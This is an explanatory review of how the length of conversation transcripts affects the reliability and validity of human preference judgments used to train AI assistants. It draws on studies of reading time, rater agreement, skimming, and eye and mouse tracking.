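# How transcript length changes the quality of human preference judgments

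## What does a rater do with a long transcript, and how is the quality of the judgment measured?

Developers of AI assistants train their systems partly on preference judgments, in which a rater reads two responses, or two whole conversations, and chooses the better one. Often the rater took no part in the conversation and knows it only from the transcript, the written record of everything the user and the system wrote. Conversations can run to many turns, and a rater who has to judge the end of one must read, or at least skim, what came before.

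### From a choice to a reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. Second, they collect preference judgments and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Third, they have the language model generate new responses, score those with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. AI systems now supply some of the preference judgments, though according to Lambert the leading labs still treat human judgments as a competitive advantage.

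The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If response A has the score r(A) and response B has the score r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable, and the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's choice. If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. In the second case, training raises B's score and lowers A's.

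This calculation doesn't include how the rater reached the choice, so someone who studied both responses and someone who glanced at them contribute the same kind of entry. Much of the other information is also lost. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, chose among six degrees of preference and wrote a sentence or two of justification, but researchers most commonly reduce such answers to "chosen" and "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater judged the response better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Mistaken choices weaken the reward model by an amount that depends partly on whether the raters' mistakes are random or shared.

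### One reply or a whole conversation

In most preference data labeled "multi-turn", the rater judges only the last reply. Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, describe the standard item as one conversation with two versions of the final assistant turn. The earlier turns are background, but they can matter a good deal. Ramnath and colleagues had a language model label the purpose of each turn (asking, giving feedback, thanking and so on) and found that users switched purpose about 70% of the time. The last message alone may therefore be a poor guide to what the user wanted.

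Other projects have raters compare complete conversations. The main reason, given by Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, is that the value of a turn can depend on what happens afterwards. Answering a query directly is usually right, but a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well may do better to ask the user a question. A rater can hardly tell whether asking was better without seeing how the user reacted and how the chatbot used that reaction. This argument doesn't establish whether raters use the extra context when they have it. Some teams collect both kinds of judgment. For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, annotators assessed single turns and the conversation as a whole.

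Judging single turns can give a different result from judging whole conversations. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared the same pairs of chatbots by different methods. In one, crowd workers talked with a chatbot and picked between two candidate replies at every turn. In another, they read two finished conversations and picked the better speaker. In one pair, one model had extra training on dialogue, and the other lacked it and often gave replies that made little sense in context. Workers who judged turn by turn preferred the better-trained model in 82% of turns, and it won the majority of turns in 93% of conversations. Workers who read finished conversations preferred it only 70% of the time. Smith and colleagues suspect that people notice a nonsensical reply more easily when it is addressed to them than when they read it afterwards.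 Their design can't quite separate the effect of taking part from the effect of judging turn by turn, since the workers who judged whole conversations also hadn't taken part in them. The conversations had only six turns per speaker. Nonsense is unlikely to be easier to spot in a transcript of a hundred messages than in one of a dozen, but the study didn't test this.

### Three lengths

"Long transcript" can mean a long shared history, long texts under comparison, or a long session of work. Studies vary these separately, and a result about one may not hold for another.

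The shared history is the earlier turns that both options have in common. Between two releases of the dataset by Wang and colleagues, the average history grew from 711 characters to 2,638, while the average reply grew only from 1,483 to 1,695. An extreme case is *G-Long* (2026), a study of memory in dialogue systems, where annotators saw four earlier sessions in full and then chose between candidate responses for the fifth.

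The compared text is whatever differs between the two options. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a project on judging AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), the compared text is two entire agent conversations. A rater can skip most of a shared history and still choose well if the last question can be understood without it. Skipping half of a compared conversation is riskier, because that half may contain the difference that should decide the choice.

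Session workload is the total amount of material one person judges. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), participants compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each. Each pair is short, but the full set is about 60,000 words, and the researchers logged the time per pair to watch for fatigue. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked each crowd worker to read ten short dialogues about films and make 18 ratings on each. The median worker finished in about 23 minutes, or under eight seconds per rating, including reading time.

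### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how often independent raters give the same label to the same item. Reliability is a broader measure of how consistent judgments of the same item are, whether they come from different people or from one person on different days. Validity is how well a judgment reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

Raw agreement flatters raters, because two people who toss coins also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives the formula as

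κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed share of items on which two raters agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Say two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs, and each picks A half the time. By chance both would pick A in a quarter of the pairs and both would pick B in another quarter, so Pe is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The raters have covered 40% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

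When the two options appear in random order, chance agreement usually stays close to 0.50 and kappa tracks raw agreement. When one label is rare, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. In *BAIT* (2026), a study of bias triggers in news, two annotators judged whether articles appealed to the popularity of an opinion. They agreed on 45 of 50 articles, but they found such appeals in only three and four articles respectively, so they would have agreed on 87% by chance, and kappa was just 0.23. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), where annotators answered yes/no questions about transcripts of AI agents talking to each other, 68% agreement on one set of questions gave a kappa of 0.27, while 76% agreement on another gave only 0.14. Kappas from a study of short dialogues and a study of long ones may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to length.

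Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation are also common measures. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of raters, for ordered scales, and when some raters skip items. The intraclass correlation applies to numerical ratings and gives the share of their variance that comes from real differences between items.

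Measured agreement depends heavily on what a coefficient treats as error. When raters judged how accurate film recommendations were, Müller and colleagues got an intraclass correlation of 0.00 from the simplest model, which treats a rater's general strictness as noise. Alpha, calculated on the order of the ratings, was 0.28. A model that estimated each rater's strictness separately gave 0.30 for a single rating and 0.69 for the average of about five. So the raters did detect something about the dialogues, though a single rating captured little of it.

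Selecting which ratings to keep also affects measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.89. That is very high for preference data, but they had first kept only the three ratings per item that agreed best and discarded items on which even those three were far apart. If long histories produced more disagreement, this filter would have removed much of the evidence.

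Raters look less reliable when they are asked to make the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where their original preference had been slight. With so small a sample, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, if people agree with themselves only about two-thirds of the time, a similar rate of agreement between two people does not show that either of them read badly.

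### Why raters can agree and be wrong

Selecting raters by how often they agree can favor the less accurate group. For example, if the longer reply is better in 60 of 100 pairs, raters who always pick the longer reply agree on all 100 pairs, with a kappa of 1.00, but are right on only 60. If two raters instead read carefully and are each right on 80 pairs, with independent mistakes, they agree on 68 pairs (64 where both are right and 4 where both are wrong), and their kappa is 0.36.

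After reviewing 132 publications, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement is some evidence of reliability, but raters can also agree because they share a misreading. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, annotators were asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal at any point in the conversation. Working independently, they stopped counting such offers once the other agent had turned the proposal down, which is a sensible reading but doesn't match the question as written. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers rated empathy more generously than experts did, and their median weighted kappa with the experts was 0.33. The researchers suggest that the workers replaced a hard judgment with an easier one about feeling. Hiring more workers of the same kind would not remove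 a bias that most of them share. Checking people against machines also helps little if both make the same mistakes, as language models and crowd workers tended to do when labelling the intent of dialogue turns in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024). Those shared mistakes raised their measured agreement without making the labels more correct.

Drawing on earlier research, James suggests that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. This is the most worrying possibility for long transcripts, because a long text at a fixed rate of pay works much like a deadline.

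Low agreement is also ambiguous, because raters may be careless, want different things from an assistant, or use different thresholds. In *BAIT*, one annotator found negativity bias in 24 of the 50 articles and the other found it in 11, which looks more like a difference in threshold than carelessness.

To measure validity, researchers need a standard outside the raters. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of long videos, has one because its makers built each pair of answers with an intended winner. It therefore reports both the agreement among human raters (an alpha of 0.781) and the share of individual ratings that favored the intended answer (93%). Ordinary chat transcripts have no intended winner, so researchers have to use expert judgments or faults they planted themselves, and both are scarce for long conversations.

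### Two opposed expectations

There are good reasons to expect longer transcripts to improve judgment. Some faults, such as repetition and self-contradiction, appear only across several turns, and raters need to see later turns to judge whether a clarifying question was worth asking. The annotators in *G-Long* had to read four earlier sessions because they were partly judging consistency with them. On this view, more text gives raters better grounds for a choice, so careful raters should converge on the same one.

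But reading a long transcript takes effort. According to the theory of satisficing in survey research, people faced with more work settle for a merely acceptable answer. Many designers of rating tasks seem to expect something similar. Wang and colleagues capped the shared history at 2,000 words. The interface in *PADMÉ* keeps tool results and policy documents closed until the rater clicks on them, and the instructions say that most pairs can be judged without them. In *PlaylistEval*, software picked out the key moments of each video and underlined the differences between the two answers. Thorough comparison is possible but slow. For *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experienced engineers compared pairs of plans and code with the source files and logs at hand, and took 68 minutes per case on average.

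Both expectations can be true of the same transcript, since it may hold more evidence while the rater takes in a smaller share of it. The outcome depends on which changes faster. Suppose a transcript grows from 2,000 to 4,000 words and the rater still reads only 2,000. The rater would have read every fault in the shorter version, but now has an even chance of missing the part that contains a randomly placed fault. Agreement between two raters will probably fall if they read different halves, but it may hold steady or even rise, while validity drops, if both read only the ending or both judge by tone. Agreement figures therefore can't show whether judgments improved without some record of what the raters did with the text. The simplest such record is time, because at a constant reading speed, twice the text should take about twice as long.

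## How much time does a long transcript need, and how much do raters give it?

The time a rater needs to read a pair in full depends on the amount of text and on how fast people read. Let S be the number of words in the shared history, A and B the numbers of words that belong to only one of the two options, and v the reading speed in words per minute. Then

reading time = (S + A + B) / v

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people fall between 175 and 300. People read fiction slightly faster, at 260, because its words are shorter.

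A rater comparing two separate transcripts of 3,000 words each has 6,000 words to read, which takes about 25 minutes at the average speed, 20 minutes at the fast end of the normal range and 34 at the slow end. If the transcripts share their first 1,500 words, the total falls to 4,500 words, or about 19 minutes for the average reader. If they differ only in a final reply of 250 words, the total is 3,250 words, or a little under 14 minutes. These savings depend on the interface showing the shared part once, or at least marking where the conversations split. Otherwise, the rater has to discover the overlap by reading it.

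The formula covers one reading at an ordinary pace and leaves out time for rereading, comparing and deciding. It also assumes continuous prose, but transcripts often contain code, tables and pasted documents, for which 238 words a minute is a poor estimate of reading speed. The result works best as a rough minimum. Raters who take far less time have probably not read everything, but taking longer doesn't show that they did.

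Much preference data is well below these lengths. In the dataset by Wang and colleagues, an average history plus two average replies is about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, and takes about four minutes to read. The equivalent text in the earlier release takes about two and a half minutes. A shared history at Wang and colleagues' 2,000-word cap would take more than eight minutes by itself.

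### Measured times for short items

For short items, raters report times close to the estimate. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) had volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, choose between two paragraph-long answers to the same question in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. The volunteers said they took about two minutes per pair. Answers from the system under test averaged 187 words, and reading two of that length takes a little over a minute and a half, which leaves less than half a minute for the choice.

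The volunteers still struggled with the length, especially when one part of an answer was correct and the rest repeated or contradicted it. When they compared the system's answers with human ones, both were often fluent and similar in style, but one eventually drifted off topic. A rater who stopped after the first few sentences would have missed this. Current models rarely ramble as these very old systems did, but a fault late in a text is just as easy to miss today.

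*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports logged times, which are better evidence than recollections. Its seven readers made six judgments on each pair of stories, and the median time over all 420 readings was 5.2 minutes. At about 450 words per story, reading a pair takes just under four minutes at the average speed, which left the typical reader nearly a minute and a half for the six judgments.

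Readers' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To read both stories in 108 seconds, a person would have to read 500 words a minute and spend no time answering the six questions. The researchers kept the fastest reader's data because the reader was an English major and professional reader who kept a steady pace throughout, and because leaving the reader out changed the overall results by only two to four percentage points, about as much as leaving out some of the slower readers.

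The second reason is weaker than it looks, because leaving out a reader who ignored the stories would also have changed the result only slightly. The seven readers together preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time. If one of them had tossed a coin for every pair, leaving that person out would have moved the figure by less than one point. The steady pace is also inconclusive, since people can skim steadily.

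Readers who had enough time still disagreed. Pairs of readers made the same choice 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance, and *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070. The stories were close in quality, and the readers wanted different things from them. Reading time can help to show that a rater didn't read the full text, but it is little help in predicting whether two raters who did will make the same choice.

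### How researchers keep the reading short

Reading long transcripts in full is expensive. Suppose a dataset has 40,000 comparisons, about as many as the one by Wang and colleagues, and each consists of two separate 3,000-word transcripts. One judgment per pair would take 16,800 hours of reading. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in language models, paid participants a base rate of $20 an hour. At that rate, the reading would cost $336,000.

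One way to save raters time is to shorten the conversations. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with teaching experience to compare human tutors with a tutoring program built on a language model. The human tutors' dialogues averaged about 10 turns, and the program's ran from 5 to 60. In internal tests, longer dialogues made the choice much slower because people kept going back and forth between the two, so the researchers showed only the first five turns of each. They expected a batch of 30 pairs to take 45 to 60 minutes, or one and a half to two minutes per pair, with four judgments on each.

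They said they cut the dialogues at five turns because the tone is usually clear by then and because five is the lower limit of average working memory. The memory argument is not very convincing here, since that limit concerns how many separate items people can hold in mind, and these dialogues stayed on the screen. The tone argument is more reasonable, but it only applies to qualities that show early.

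Excerpts are a poor way to judge how concise a conversation is. The program's conversations had more utterances than the human tutors' in 135 of the 210 pairs and fewer in 68, yet the raters tended to find the program more concise. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that true length is not a strong predictor of perceived conciseness. But the raters had seen only the first five turns of each dialogue, so they couldn't know which one went on longer. Cutting the dialogues saved time, though it meant that raters compared the conciseness of the openings rather than the whole conversations.

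Another solution is to have raters read samples. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) tested the memory of language models with artificial conversations ranging from about 128,000 to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). At three words to every four tokens, an average reader would need nearly seven hours for one of the shortest conversations and over 500 hours for one of the longest. The researchers considered full reading impractical, so they told their two annotators to read the first 25 turns, 25 in the middle and 25 near the end, plus some random turns in between.

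Those 75 turns cover very different shares of the conversations:

| Conversation size (tokens) | Average number of turns | Share covered by the 75 fixed turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128,000 | 107 | 70% |
| 500,000 | 416 | 18% |
| 1 million | 842 | 9% |
| 10 million | 7,757 | 1% |

Sampling works for repeated faults. If a million-token conversation has ten faults in random places, the fixed turns have about a 60% chance of including at least one, compared with 9% if there is only one fault. The annotators rated single conversations for coherence, realism and depth, which a sample can reasonably show. Sampling is much riskier when the judgment depends on one mistake, as it may when raters choose between two conversations.

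The two annotators agreed well on a trial set of 20 conversations, with kappas from 0.70 to 0.78. But they had trained together and been told to read the same blocks of turns, so their agreement gives no information about the turns neither read. The ten-million-token conversations, of which the annotators saw the smallest share, got the highest average ratings for realism and depth (4.8 and 5 out of 5). These conversations may be better, but the annotators also had the least chance of finding fault with them.

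Conversations can also stay short because the people having them must also rate them. For their benchmark, Lubrano and colleagues had participants talk with a model and, for each turn, note their mood, answer at least ten yes/no questions, write their own ideal reply and compare three versions of the response. The researchers expected each conversation to take 30 to 90 minutes. They required at least five exchanges and set no maximum, but the median conversation had six turns, the longest had 11, and only 38 of 200 went past six. They attribute the short conversations to the work that each turn required. The bonus of $50 for every ten accepted conversations was the same for short and long ones, so it gave participants no incentive to keep talking.

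### Rating time and agreement in two translation campaigns

Machine translation researchers have data on raters who were given longer texts. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a large human evaluation each year, in which bilingual raters score translated news articles from 0 to 100. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared the 2019 and 2020 campaigns, with about 13,000 article scores from each. In both years, raters scored each segment of an article, usually a sentence, and then the whole article.

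In 2019, raters saw one segment at a time and could neither go back nor look ahead. After the last segment, they saw the whole article as a block of source text and a block of translation, without matching sentences lined up. In 2020, they saw the whole article on one scrolling screen from the start, with each source sentence next to its translation. They could also revise earlier scores, but changed fewer than 2% of them.

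| | WMT19 | WMT20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for a task of 200 segments | 66 min | 111 min |
| Time per short article (up to about 10 segments) | 2 min 2 s | 2 min 48 s |
| Time per long article (more than about 20 segments) | 6 min 54 s | 12 min 1 s |
| Time for the final article score alone | 12 s | 6 s |
| Kappa, article scores* | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Kappa, average of segment scores* | 0.48 | 0.41 |
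| Krippendorff's alpha, article scores* | 0.34 | 0.28 |

*Four languages that both campaigns covered. The kappas count two scores as equal if they differ by 15 points or less.

Total time rose with article length in both years because each extra segment needed its own score. The time spent on the final article score kept rising with length in 2020, but in 2019 it stopped rising once articles passed about 20 segments. Agreement on the article scores fell as articles got longer in 2020. In 2019 it leveled off, and for the longest articles it was higher than in 2020.

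Grundkiewicz and colleagues suspect that the 2019 screen overloaded raters, who may have stopped reading thoroughly and given a safe, middling score instead. That would explain why the time stopped rising, and why agreement held up, since people who all give safe scores agree with each other. The final scores in 2019 also fit this explanation. For long articles, they matched the average of the rater's own segment scores, recorded a few minutes earlier, less closely than for shorter articles. In 2020 the match improved for articles of more than 25 segments.

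Safe scores could easily inflate the kappa in this study. To correct for chance, the researchers assumed that a random rater would spread scores evenly from 1 to 100. If all raters gave every long article a score between 70 and 85, any two scores would count as equal and kappa would be 1, however good or bad the translations were. Krippendorff's alpha accounts for the actual spread of scores, and the version that treats scores as points on a continuous scale is higher for 2019 than for 2020. This makes it hard to say which screen gave more reliable article scores, although the researchers favor the 2020 one. The alpha result also gives no sign that raters bunched their scores in 2019 in general, but they may have done so only on long articles. Checking whether scores for those articles lie closer together would test this directly. The researchers looked at the spread of segment scores, but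 to explain a different result.

There are other reasons for caution. The two campaigns used different articles and translation systems, and shared only four of their eight languages. The screens differed in several ways, so it isn't clear whether the lined-up sentences, the constant view of the whole article or something else made the difference. Article lengths varied naturally, and long news articles may also differ from short ones in subject and difficulty. The researchers say a firm conclusion would need a test with the same articles, translations and raters on both screens.

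The result applies only partly to transcripts. A 20-segment news article probably has around 500 words, far fewer than a long conversation, but checking it against a foreign-language source takes more effort per word than reading a chat. The translation raters also had to go through every sentence before giving an overall score, which a rater choosing between two long transcripts usually doesn't have to do. If people cut corners on the final score even after a required first reading, we would expect them to cut more when no such reading is required. However, the 2020 curve suggests that 20 segments is not a fixed limit on people's patience, and that layout may affect how much time they are willing to spend.

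### What a flat time curve can mean

Rating times that stay the same as transcripts get longer suggest that raters skim the longer ones. If raters spend ten minutes on a pair whether it has 2,000 words in total or 6,000, reading every word would take a speed of 200 words a minute for the shorter pair and 600 for the longer one. The speeds would have to be higher still if raters also need time to decide. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have different "gears" for reading, except for the difference between reading a text and scanning it. A rater who gets through 600 words a minute has therefore probably scanned or skipped a good part of the text.

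But time can level off for other reasons, as in the 2019 translation campaign. Raters took an average of 12 seconds to give the article score, which is enough to read about 48 words, so they can't have reread the whole article. They had just read it sentence by sentence, though, and may have needed only a moment to decide. If so, the flat curve shows how long people take to decide, which doesn't have to increase with the length of the text.

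Raters may also stop early for a good reason. If one assistant misunderstands the user's request in its second reply and never recovers, a rater can choose correctly without finishing either transcript. Transcripts may also be long because they contain pasted code or repeated drafts, which a rater can sometimes skip safely. Showing that raters read less of the text therefore doesn't by itself show that they judged it worse.

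Data cleaning can also flatten a curve. To remove guesses and interruptions, Grundkiewicz and colleagues dropped the fastest tenth and the slowest tenth of times and excluded people who hadn't finished their task. This is sensible, but if the same cutoff applies to texts of all lengths, the slowest tenth will be mostly long texts, including those that raters read very carefully, and the fastest tenth will include many of the skimmers. Both campaigns were cleaned the same way, so cleaning probably doesn't explain the difference between them, but it could distort a single curve from another project.

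Rising times are ambiguous too, because a timer keeps running while a rater answers the phone or rereads a confusing passage. Even a clear change of pace within one text has more than one explanation. In 2020, raters spent 86 seconds on average on the first three segments of an article and 51 on the last three. Grundkiewicz and colleagues think the later segments took less work because raters had read ahead and remembered the context. Raters who were getting tired or bored would produce the same times. This ambiguity limits the use of minimum times for catching careless raters, so some researchers also track mouse or eye movements to see where in the text raters spent their time.

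## Which parts of the text do raters read?

Two raters who each spend four minutes on a pair may have read different parts of it. Researchers record where on the screen a reader looks or moves the mouse to find out which parts were read. Three recent datasets contain such recordings for preference judgments, all with fairly short texts.

### Raters who had to uncover the text

The largest of the three, PreferRead, comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). 300 crowd workers each judged ten pairs of chatbot responses from an older public dataset, and three workers judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The screen showed a prompt and the two responses, all blurred. Moving the mouse over the text brought a small area into focus, and software logged when the cursor entered and left each character.

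To measure reading from the log, the researchers added up the time the cursor spent on each word. They excluded stops shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the cursor was probably just passing, and stops longer than four seconds, when the worker was probably distracted. Word coverage is the percentage of words with a stop of at least 160 milliseconds. They counted re-reading separately for the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. For example, a worker who reads the prompt, response A and response B, then spends at least a second back on A, has re-read A.

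Coverage averaged 59% for prompts and 55% for responses, but these figures can understate how much workers read, because readers recognize many short or predictable words without looking straight at them. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 39 people had their eyes tracked and skipped 31% of words even under the most generous time limit. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a lab study without blurring, 24 people judged responses averaging 58 words, and the eye tracker registered no look at 51% of the words. Responses that short take about 15 seconds to read, so impatience is unlikely to explain such a high figure. Some of it is probably measurement error, since the software had to guess which word each look belonged to. Coverage is therefore more useful for comparing parts of a text than for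 estimating how much of it people read.

In PreferRead, workers rarely skipped words at the start of a response, apart from the label "Assistant:", and skipped more as the response went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. (These counts must define skipping more narrowly than coverage does, because 45% of a typical response would be about 60 words.) Rejected responses were also slightly shorter, so workers skipped roughly 17% of the rejected response and 11% of the chosen one. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people often recognize the worse response early and stop reading it. Reading less of a response could also lead people to reject it, because they see fewer of its merits.

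Workers re-read at least one section in 54% of trials. They went back to the chosen response in 38% of trials, to the prompt in 26% and to the rejected response in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% ended on the response they then chose. They seem to re-read more to check the response they already favor than to reconsider the other one.

The prompts could include earlier turns of the conversation, like a short shared history. In one example, the worker spent more time on the user's questions about eggs than on the assistant's long, confused reply. Skimming this way is sensible if the judgment depends mainly on what the user wants, but the rater could miss a contradiction between the assistant's new reply and something it said earlier.

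### Reading depth and agreement

The three workers on each pair often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. De Langis and colleagues compared the reading behavior of workers who agreed with each other and workers who didn't:

| | Agreed | Disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word coverage | 58% | 57% |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Overlap in the words they focused on (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.13 |

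The differences in reading time and in moves are statistically clear but small. The overlap result fell short of the study's threshold for significance, and coverage made no detectable difference. Workers who agreed re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. Close pairs probably explain much of this, because they make people slow down, compare repeatedly and disagree.

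The researchers think the coverage result suggests that skimming does not necessarily harm judgment quality. But workers who skip the same endings can agree with each other and still miss the faults in those endings.

Low coverage also has different causes, whose effects on agreement may cancel out in an average. Careful workers can stop early when one response is plainly bad and still agree, while careless workers stop early on any pair and agree less. Telling these cases apart would require pairs with a known right answer, which PreferRead doesn't have.

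The dataset also provides little evidence about long texts. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words, about a minute and a half of reading, and the longest item had 825 words. The researchers left out the longest tenth of items to reduce the burden on workers, but people would be most tempted to skim those items.

The blurred display may also have changed how people read. It hides the upcoming words that readers normally use to decide where to look next, and readers have to move their hand to see each line. This could encourage skipping, although some people in a pilot study said the small window helped them focus. Others complained that it slowed them down, and the times in the table correspond to only 178 to 190 words a minute. The blur covered both responses, so it can't easily explain why workers skipped more of the one they rejected, but it may have affected how much they skipped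 overall.

### What happens as responses get longer

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) recorded people in a setting closer to ordinary chat, with none of the text blurred. Its dataset, IFLLM, covers 59 crowd workers who picked a topic, asked at least three questions about it, and either rated one model's replies or compared two models' replies side by side. The website logged each worker's mouse position about ten times a second, along with an estimate of where they were looking based on their own webcam. The workers judged their own conversations, so they may have been more interested in the text than third-party raters would be.

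With short responses, raters reached the end quickly and then reread the text. As responses got longer, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved down the text more slowly. Mouse tracks show the same pattern. Mouse position matches gaze fairly well for long responses, because people have to scroll, but only weakly for short ones.

These results are averages, which can hide differences between readers. If the average position halfway through a session is 40% of the way down, everyone may be at 40%, or half the readers may be at 70% and half at 10%. When Chang and colleagues grouped the individual tracks, they found that some people read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back, and some barely read the response. They had already removed 24 workers after checking gaze data and written summaries for signs of low effort, so people who barely read may be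 more common in data without such checks.

Although the sessions had several turns, the researchers analyzed each question and answer separately. The results therefore don't show whether people read the fifth reply less closely than the first, or how often they scrolled back to earlier turns.

### Predicting the choice from the reading

Reading traces help somewhat in predicting which response a person will prefer. For the 695 side-by-side comparisons in IFLLM, models given only the question and the two responses predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, barely above chance. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached 64% when Chang and colleagues gave it 50 features, mostly from the gaze and mouse tracks. Accuracy fell to 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data.

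The real gain may be smaller than nine points, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all 695 comparisons, including those they later used to test the predictions. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%, a gain of five or six points.

People were more likely to prefer a response the further down they had read, which fits the skipping in PreferRead. It is again unclear whether reading further makes people like a response more, or whether they keep reading because they already like it. If reading further is partly the cause, a response with a dull opening can lose before the reader reaches its best part.

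Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, however, found that readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones, though these labels came from the original dataset and not from the people whose eyes they tracked. Both results could be right if people spend more total time on a response they like but slow down at anything strange. A long look at a passage is not a sign of approval. In one PreferRead example, a worker comparing ideas for flavoring beef patties lingered on a claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and chose that response anyway.

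### Why readers leave a passage

Stopping partway through a passage can be a sensible use of time. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, propose that skimmers track how quickly they are learning something useful. When the rate drops below a threshold, which is higher under time pressure, they jump to the start of the next passage. This is a form of satisficing, because readers stay with a passage as long as it is good enough and never compare all the passages.

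Suppose each paragraph of a text takes 30 seconds to read and gives the reader three useful ideas in the first ten seconds, one in the next ten and none in the last ten. A reader with one minute can finish two paragraphs and get eight ideas, or spend ten seconds on the start of each of six paragraphs and get 18.

To test whether skimming works, Duggan and Payne gave students articles of about 3,000 words on hypnosis or attention-deficit disorder and a little over five minutes to read, too little time to finish at a normal pace. Students either skimmed the whole article or read half of it straight through. They then judged 54 statements about the article as true or false. The skimmers did better on statements about the main ideas, but no better on minor details or inferences. They were also more inclined to answer "true", even when the statement was false, perhaps because they thought they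 had understood more than they had.

Much of the benefit of skimming seems to come from spreading the reading across the text. In a second experiment, skimmers had no clear advantage over a comparison group that read half of every paragraph. Skimming also gave no benefit over reading half the pages when readers could reach the pages only through a menu hierarchy, but the benefit for main ideas returned when there were more links between pages.

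Eye tracking showed that skimmers spent more time on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, on paragraphs near the top of a page than on those lower down, and on earlier pages of the article than on later ones. In *Skim reading by satisficing*, a later analysis of the same eye movements, Duggan and Payne report that readers directed their attention to the most important information and remembered the meaning better as a result.

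Bai and colleagues apply a similar idea to single eye movements, using a computer model that balances the expected gain in understanding against time and effort. Their 39 readers had 30, 60 or 90 seconds per text. With 30 seconds instead of 90, the share of skipped words rose from 31% to 39%, readers went back to earlier words about half as often, and the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions fell from 83% to 59%. Reading speed rose only from 166 to 192 words a minute. People in a hurry apparently save time mostly by leaving things out, which reduces their understanding even when they do it rationally.

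The strategy works well for getting the gist of an article whose author put the main points first. It works less well for comparing two transcripts, which may differ in quality only because of one false claim or forgotten instruction. Such an error can be anywhere in the text, and skimming did not help students remember details of this kind. Raters also have less reason to read on than the students did. The students expected a test on the whole text, while a rater paid a fixed fee per item often gains nothing from finding a fault near the end.

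### Later turns and overall ratings

Several studies found that raters give more weight to later turns than to the first ones. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) analyzed ratings of single turns and of whole dialogues, in datasets that averaged between 8 and 15 turns. They report that later turns had more effect on the overall rating, but don't say how much more. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that a successful suggestion in the final turn counted for more than the turns before it. When workers in IFLLM compared a model's current reply with its previous one, they preferred the current one 70% of the time, although follow-up answers may have been better.

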